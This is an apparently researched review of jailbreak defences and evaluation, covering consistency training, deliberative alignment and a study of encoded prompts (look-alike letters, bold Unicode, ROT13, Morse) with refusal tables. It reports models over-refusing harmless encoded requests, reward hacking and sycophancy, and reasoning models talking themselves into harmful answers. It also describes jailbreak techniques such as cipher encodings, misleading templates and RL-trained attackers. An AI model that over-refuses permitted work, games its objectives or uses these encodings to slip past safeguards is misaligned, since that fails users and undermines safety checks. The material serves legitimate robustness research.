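Activation matching was the gentlest method. On Gemma 3 27B, it reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks only from 76.4% to 56.3%, but the model answered all the disguised harmless prompts afterwards, slightly more than before. Irpan and colleagues suspect that it teaches the model to recognise fewer unsafe prompts, but more accurately. It worked much better against the attacks on Gemma 2 27B, where their success rate fell from 71.3% to 13.5%.

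The tests mixed disguises used in training with new ones, and the results do not separate the two or include a rate for encodings. Even the over-refusal figures are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers agreed with their automatic judge on only 79% of a sample of difficult cases.

Consistency training also depends on the model's response to the plain request. If the model answers a plain harmful request, output matching will teach it to answer the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues filtered out such pairs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a related problem in experiments on other behaviour, where the same methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) but increased sycophancy. Its explanation is that sycophancy is a coherent strategy, so making a model more consistent can strengthen it, while reward hacking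 varies from case to case.

### Letting the model correct its own answers

Output matching trains on responses that the model wrote before training began. The model learns to copy these refusals but gets no feedback on what it would now write itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads the model to memorise the wording of the training examples.

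In their version, the model being trained is the student and a frozen copy of the original is the teacher. The student reads the disguised request x′ and writes a response y. The teacher reads the plain request x and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. Training reduces the difference

δₜ = log π_S(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_S and π_T are the probabilities assigned by the student and the teacher.

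Suppose the student begins its reply to the critic's story with "Sure". The student gives this word a probability of 0.6, but the teacher, which is given only the plain question, gives it 0.01. The difference is ln(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1, so training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the student began with "Sorry", at 0.2 against the teacher's 0.8, the difference would be about −1.4 and training would make the word more likely. The student writes new responses at every step, which takes more computation than copying saved responses but means the corrections apply to its current behaviour.

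The jailbreak experiment used 100 HarmBench requests for training, each paired with a version disguised by PAIR, and 100 other HarmBench requests, also disguised by PAIR, for testing. This is the easiest level of test, and on-policy training and output matching performed about equally well on it. Before training, attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 38% on Qwen3-8B and 36% on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On-policy training reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 1%, and output matching to 0%, 4% and 0%.

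Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished model, using GRPO as CHASE did. These attackers succeeded on 97% of requests on average against the original models. Against output matching, they succeeded on about 12% with Qwen3-4B and 4% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% against on-policy training. The paper is inconsistent about the average attack success rate against output matching, which the results section puts at 5%, the abstract implies is 13%, and the introduction gives as 87%. Only the 5% figure agrees with the rates for the individual models.

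An attacker trained against the finished model is a harder test than the one GPT-5.6 faced. Still, the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of training rounds, so a stronger one might do better.

On gpt-oss-20b, output matching and on-policy training made the model about equally robust, but output matching badly damaged its abilities. Its accuracy fell below 10% on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and it refused far more requests. A model this impaired is hard to jailbreak because it can do little of anything. On-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability, which is probably the strongest argument for it.

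### Pairing plain text with encodings

These experiments provide little evidence about changed encodings, but a developer could apply output matching or on-policy training to them directly by pairing a plain English request with the same request in Kiswahili or Morse code. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach to translation. It trains on requests from XSafety, a collection of 2,800 prompts in ten languages, without responses from any outside source.

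Such pairs could also include harmless requests. If the plain request is for tonight's film times, the model answers normally, and training would teach it to give the same answer to the Morse version. A model trained on both kinds of pair could not do well by refusing everything in Morse code, so the harm gap might remain when the encoding changes. The developer would still have to choose the encodings, and the model would have to be able to read them. It is unclear whether practice with Morse code would help with another cipher.

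### Teaching the policy itself

Most safety training gives a model examples of what to refuse and leaves it to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
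2. For each of a set of prompts, it adds the relevant part of the safety policy to the system prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a judge model that can see the policy filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it without being shown it.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, with the judge model supplying the reward.

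Step 3 resembles consistency training because the model learns to behave the same way without the policy as it did when given the policy. People write the policy but not the example answers. Anthropic's classifiers learn only the labels that follow from their constitution, while OpenAI's model learns to reason with the text of the rules.

OpenAI found that o1, an early model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at balancing refusals of StrongREJECT's jailbreaks against answers to XSTest's harmless questions. This is a better sign than a low attack success rate alone. All these models are now outdated, and the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the policy and how much from the ability to reason.

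In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned that people had designed the test jailbreaks against models that do not reason in this way. He expected new jailbreaks aimed at the reasoning.

### Decoding first, then judging

Reasoning can get around mismatched generalisation. If the model writes out the decoded request before deciding what to do, it turns an unfamiliar prompt into a plain sentence of the kind its safety training covered. The training then needs to work only on plain text, because the model's general ability to decode handles the disguise.

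In an example from OpenAI, a user asked o1 how to take payments that the police could not trace. The user wrote the request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused.

The reasoning also includes a suspicion that the user chose the cipher to get around the policy. This may have contributed to the refusal, but a single harmful example cannot show how much. Mowshowitz thinks a model could detect most jailbreaks he has seen by checking whether the prompt looks like one. That check might also lead it to refuse a harmless puzzle in ROT13, which it would not do if it instead worked out what the user wants and checked whether the policy allows it.

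OpenAI tests the idea more directly in its accompanying paper, where it limits the safety training to unencoded English and evaluates the model on other languages and encodings. In its summary, OpenAI describes generalisation to unfamiliar situations as strong but gives no figures. High scores on this test would be good evidence that safety training in English can carry over to encoded requests, provided the model still answered harmless questions in the same encodings.

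*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) also found that training models to reason about each request made them significantly more robust to attacks outside the training data, whereas models trained only to refuse relied on superficial shortcuts.

The policy text may matter less than practice in reasoning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that giving models a detailed safety code made them less helpful and did not reliably make them safer. The models tended to match requests against the code, which left them vulnerable to dangers it did not mention. Training them to reason from varied cases reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. If the same holds for disguised prompts, practice in working out what a request means would protect models better than a policy that forbids "harmful requests in cipher".

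### Where the reasoning can fail

Reasoning helps with an encoding only if the model decodes the request, recognises the harm and acts on its own judgment.

A model cannot judge a request in a cipher it cannot read, though it can seldom answer one usefully either. Reasoning probably lets a model decode ciphers it could not read at a glance, which exposes it to more disguises. The protection that reasoning provides must therefore improve as the model becomes able to decode more ciphers. That protection may also disappear when a developer or user turns reasoning off to save time, as Irpan and colleagues did with Gemini.

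**Judging.** A model may decode the request correctly and still reason its way to answering it. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models did this after further training on only mathematics or computer code. One of their strategies was to invent innocent assumptions about the user. Given the cinema request, such a model might decide that the user is probably testing the cinema's security, and then explain how to get in. A collection of disguised prompts would not reveal this problem, because the user has not supplied the framing.

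Training a model to reason about a policy also does not necessarily remove its earlier unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment back to the base model.

A model can decode a disguised request and judge it harmful, yet still give an unsafe answer. The sudden drop in the tendency to refuse that Yin and colleagues observed is one example. *ACTR* (2026) found a similar failure across languages. Its models identified the danger when they reasoned in English but still gave unsafe answers in other languages.

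*ACTR* trained models to keep their reasoning and answers consistent, then tested them in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, which the training had left out. The attack success rate on Gemma 4 12B fell from 9.4% to 5.6%. This is direct evidence that safety training on reasoning models can carry over to new languages, although the starting rate was low and fell by less than half.

Tests that use translated prompts may also miss some failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English prompts with translations and with prompts adapted to local groups, institutions and events. It found that results in English did not predict safety in other languages, and that the adapted prompts exposed failures that translation missed. Other languages were not always worse, since Llama failed most often in English. A model that paraphrases a foreign-language request in English as it reasons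 might therefore still misjudge the request if the harm depends on a local name or event that its English safety training never mentioned.

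## Tests with encoded prompts: Tülu 3 and three other models

Neither Rapid Response's Morse test nor CHASE's translation test included harmless requests in the same encoding, so the models could have refused because of the encoding rather than the content. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on both harmful and harmless encoded requests. With one encoding, one model refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones.

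Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that change the form of a request, along with two benchmarks of over-refusal. Only Handa and colleagues had measured how often encoded harmless requests set off a false alarm. They rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them safe while keeping the alarming words, and the false-alarm rate reached 40% on gpt-oss-20b with one of their ciphers. Wei and colleagues had tried a single harmless control request with each attack, which is too few to give a rate, and neither benchmark mentions encodings.

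### Matched requests in three forms

The four models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Tülu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from the base version of Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, but the measurement problems apply to any model.

The requests come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, such as defamation. A model therefore cannot separate the two sets by topic alone. The harmful requests are longer on average (86 characters versus 74), but adjusting for length changed the results by at most 2.4 points.

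Each model received every request in three forms:

- Plain text.
- The attack's template around plain text. The template is a line announcing that the request is encoded, which in this case is untrue.
- The same template around encoded text.

The main encoding replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look like them. A person would hardly notice the change, but the model receives about four times as many tokens as it would for the original text.

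Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate the encoded requests, and the models succeeded 88% to 98% of the time. In a later check, three of the models read harmless and harmful requests about equally well, while Tülu read 78% of the harmless ones and 88% of the harmful ones. Differences in refusal are therefore unlikely to come from differences in understanding.

### Llama and Qwen under the same encoding

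In plain text, Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so its harm gap, the difference between the two rates, was 82 points. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, and the gap was zero. Qwen's refusal rates in plain text were almost the same as Llama's, but it kept a gap of 61 points with look-alike letters.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Gap | Look-alikes, harmful | Look-alikes, harmless | Gap |
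|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

On a test with only harmful prompts, Llama would score 99% and Qwen 91%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this difference is probably real, but it is small and favors the model that responds less to meaning. Llama would rank first of the four models on such a test, although it ranks last by harm gap.

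The four models refused between 38% and 95% of harmful requests in plain text. With look-alike letters, the range shrank to 8 points. In simulations, four identical models tested on 100 prompts each typically differed by 4 points through chance alone, and rarely by more than 7, so the 8-point range gives little basis for ranking the models. By contrast, the models treated harmless requests much alike in plain text and very differently once encoded.

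Mistral's results would be especially misleading without the harmless requests, because the encoding would seem to have made the model safer. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

These models mostly refused harmful requests written in look-alike letters, although mismatched generalisation would predict that such requests get through. However, the encoding made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all such text, since few people have an honest reason to write it. That reason would not apply to translated requests, because many people write in Kiswahili for ordinary purposes.

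### A second encoding with a different failure

Zhang and colleagues also tried Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Llama, Qwen and Tülu read these perfectly, but Mistral could not read them at all.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Tülu | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | Not meaningful |

These results look more like ordinary mismatched generalisation. Tülu 3 refused 95% of harmful requests in plain text but only 44% in bold letters, although it could read bold letters. The study measured refusal and not harmful content, so some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless.

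A test with only harmful prompts would detect this drop, so the argument against such tests is strongest for encodings that make models refuse all kinds of prompts more often. The test would still rank the models misleadingly. Mistral would come first with a perfect score because it could not read the prompts, and Llama would rank above Tülu despite having a smaller harm gap.

The harm gap can also be misleading on its own. With look-alike letters, Tülu refused 93% of harmful requests and 51% of harmless ones, a gap of 42 points. With bold letters, it refused 44% and 6%, a gap of 38 points. The gaps are nearly equal, but the main problem is refusing harmless requests in the first case and failing to refuse harmful ones in the second. A developer would need different training data to fix each problem, so a report should give both refusal rates as well as the difference.

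### The template and the characters

An encoded attack usually changes both the characters of a prompt and the wording around it, so comparing it only with plain text attributes both effects to the encoding. Testing the plain text inside the same template separates them. Any fall in the harm gap when the template is added comes from the wording, and any further fall when the text is also encoded comes from the changed characters.

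In a separate run on Llama, the gap was 83 points in plain text, 16 with the template alone, and −1 with the template and encoded text. Adding the template reduced the gap by 67 points, and encoding the text reduced it by another 17.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Lost to the template | Lost to the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
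| Qwen | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

Llama's refusals of harmless plain-English requests rose from 10% to 83% when a template labeled them as encoded. For example, Llama might well refuse to say which films are showing tonight if the user added a line claiming that the question was in code. Qwen hardly reacted to the template, and all of its measurable loss came from the encoded characters. The template affected Tülu more than the characters did, and the 9 points Tülu lost to the characters could be due to chance. The template's apparent benefit to Mistral could also be due to chance.

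The division is less exact than the table suggests. Since the template alone made Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests, changing the characters could add at most 17 percentage points. Look-alike letters might have had a large effect without the template, but the researchers did not test this. The template also contains a false statement when the text is plain, and Llama may have refused because of the contradiction.

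Even so, the distinction is useful for choosing training data. For Llama, harmless requests that announce an encoding would probably be a better place to start than harmless requests in look-alike letters. A developer who saw only Llama's result on encoded text might collect thousands of the latter. For Qwen, the data needs to address the changed characters themselves.

### Tülu 3 stage by stage

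The four models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what kind of training preserves the harm gap. Tülu 3 allows a closer comparison because Ai2 released the model after each of three training stages. These were, in order, supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on all three versions.

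| Measure | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain, harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Look-alikes, harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alikes, harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Encoded harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Shortfall | 35 | 50 | 34 |

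Over the whole process, the plain gap rose by 25 points and the encoded gap by 26, so the encoded gap remained almost as far below the plain gap as it was at the start. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The gain on encoded text is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the later stages do not repair the damage done by the encoding, but that depends on how one measures the damage. The encoded gap was 36% of the plain gap after the first stage and 58% after the last, so it is fairer to say that the later training helped with encoded requests but left a large problem.

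Testing with harmful prompts alone would not have shown any of this progress. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five prompts that could be due to chance. A developer might have concluded that the later stages made the model slightly less safe.

The plain-text results are just as necessary. An earlier version of the analysis lacked them, and when refusals of encoded harmless requests fell, the researchers took this as a sign that training was undoing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew the claim after finding that refusals of plain-text harmless requests had fallen too.

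Tülu 3's fine-tuning data include WildJailbreak, a collection from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* that consists mostly of framings. The study cannot show whether WildJailbreak helped with encodings, because it was added at the first stage and all three versions had trained on it. Tülu 3 kept a gap of 45 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built on the same base model, kept none. WildJailbreak is only one possible reason, since the two models differ in nearly everything that happened after pretraining.

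Researchers could make part of the missing comparison with Ai2's public *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, a version of the first-stage model trained without the safety data. Zhang and colleagues did not test this model. Comparing it with the ordinary first-stage model would show the combined effect of the safety data. Measuring the effect of WildJailbreak alone would require training another version that leaves out only that collection.

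### When an echo counts as a refusal

Models often respond to an encoded prompt by repeating it. Someone who asks for film times in code may get the same code back, which is neither an answer nor a refusal. The judge in this study, GPT-5 mini, was instructed to count both these repetitions and irrelevant replies as refusals.

To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge 1,500 encoded requests in place of replies. It labelled all of them refusals, although none contained a refusal. When they added the encoded request to the end of a real reply, at most 9% of the verdicts changed. The judge could handle encoded text in a reply as long as the reply also contained other text.

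They also had two models from other companies label a sample of 200 replies. They estimated that 63% of the replies the judge had marked as refusals were echoes or irrelevant replies according to one model's labels, and 49% according to the other's. In this study, "refused" therefore often means only that the model did not engage with the request.

The researchers recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected any result that moved by more than its margin of error. Llama's result with look-alike letters passed. Llama had echoed 11 harmful and 26 harmless requests, and leaving these out moved the gap by only 0.2 points. But the check does not remove irrelevant replies, so some of Llama's apparent caution may still be confusion.

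Another encoding inserts invisible characters between the letters, and its result depended on how echoes were treated. The final version of Tülu 3 had a reported harm gap of 46 points, but the gap rose to 69 when echoes were left out and fell to 17 when they were all counted as refusals. The researchers rightly rejected this result.

Checking for harmful answers instead of refusals can produce the opposite error. The researchers' own jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests as successful attacks, because it was detecting whether the model had complied, whatever the request. They therefore published no attack success rates, and it is unknown how often the encoded requests drew harmful content.

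Other judges make different mistakes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same replies and the same four labels. One judge never used the compliance label in 900 replies, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time. This was possible because most of the replies were not compliant. The reported compliance rate on the main datasets varied by a factor of 22 to 25 depending on the judge. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal an unused label, and it requires no human labels.

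Encoded prompts also produce garbled replies, which are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that do well on ordinary harmful text can fall to near chance on the distorted output of attacks, and that averaging several judges did not fix this.

It helps to label off-topic replies separately from refusals and jailbreaks. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests spoken requests that mix languages, uses a third label, deflection, for these replies. Its judge matched human labels in 306 of 360 comparisons and confused refusals with jailbreaks in only two. In 39 of the 54 errors, it confused deflections with jailbreaks, so a tester who checks labels by hand would do best to focus on those two categories.

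### What a sound test needs

Zhang and colleagues' main finding rests on one encoding, look-alike letters, the only one of the seven they tried that passed their checks on all four models. Two others, including Base64, couldn't be read by any of the models, and three more drew too many echoes on three models each. The echo check also tended to reject encodings with larger harm gaps, so a collapse may be less typical than these results suggest. In September, Rivasseau (2026) reported in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that unfamiliar ciphers can still get harmful answers from larger, frontier models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

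A developer who has trained a model on disguised stories and look-alike letters can use the mistakes above to help design a test of whether that training carries over to Morse code.

1. Keep both Morse code and the test requests out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on plain requests, and it separated encoded versions of the same requests almost perfectly. On requests it had not seen, it scored only 0.62 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It had partly learned to recognise individual requests, and a fine-tuned model could do the same.
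2. Check that the model can read Morse code, using harmless text. When Maskey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet merely to decipher Caesar-cipher texts, it reproduced 99% of the harmless ones exactly but only 64% of the harmful requests. A tester who checked reading ability on harmful text could mistake refusals for a failure to understand.
3. Send matched harmful and harmless requests in plain text, with the template alone, in Morse code alone, and with both.
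4. Label refusals, useful answers, and echoes or other non-answers separately. Publish the counts, and have people check a sample from each encoding.
5. Test the model before and after the training, and compare it with one trained in the same way without the disguised examples. Otherwise the developer cannot tell what those examples contributed.
6. Repeat the test with other held-out encodings and report each separately. Llama's harm gap was zero with look-alike letters and 18 points with bold ones, and an average would hide the difference.

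The comparison with the untrained model in step 5 matters for over-refusal too. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that one model, RWKV-6, refused 32% of harmless prompts both with and without the paper's new defence, so the defence did not add to its refusals. The defence acts only when a detector fires, and the detector fired on all of the jailbreaks and none of the 100 harmless prompts. If those harmless prompts were in ordinary form, though, the detector may have been recognising the disguise rather than the harm. Testing it on harmless prompts in the same disguise would show which it was recognising.

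The test also needs enough requests. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the margin of error on Tülu's encoded harm gap is about 11 points either way. The margin for a comparison between two such models is about 16 points, too wide to detect a modest benefit from new training data. Halving these margins would take 400 requests of each kind.
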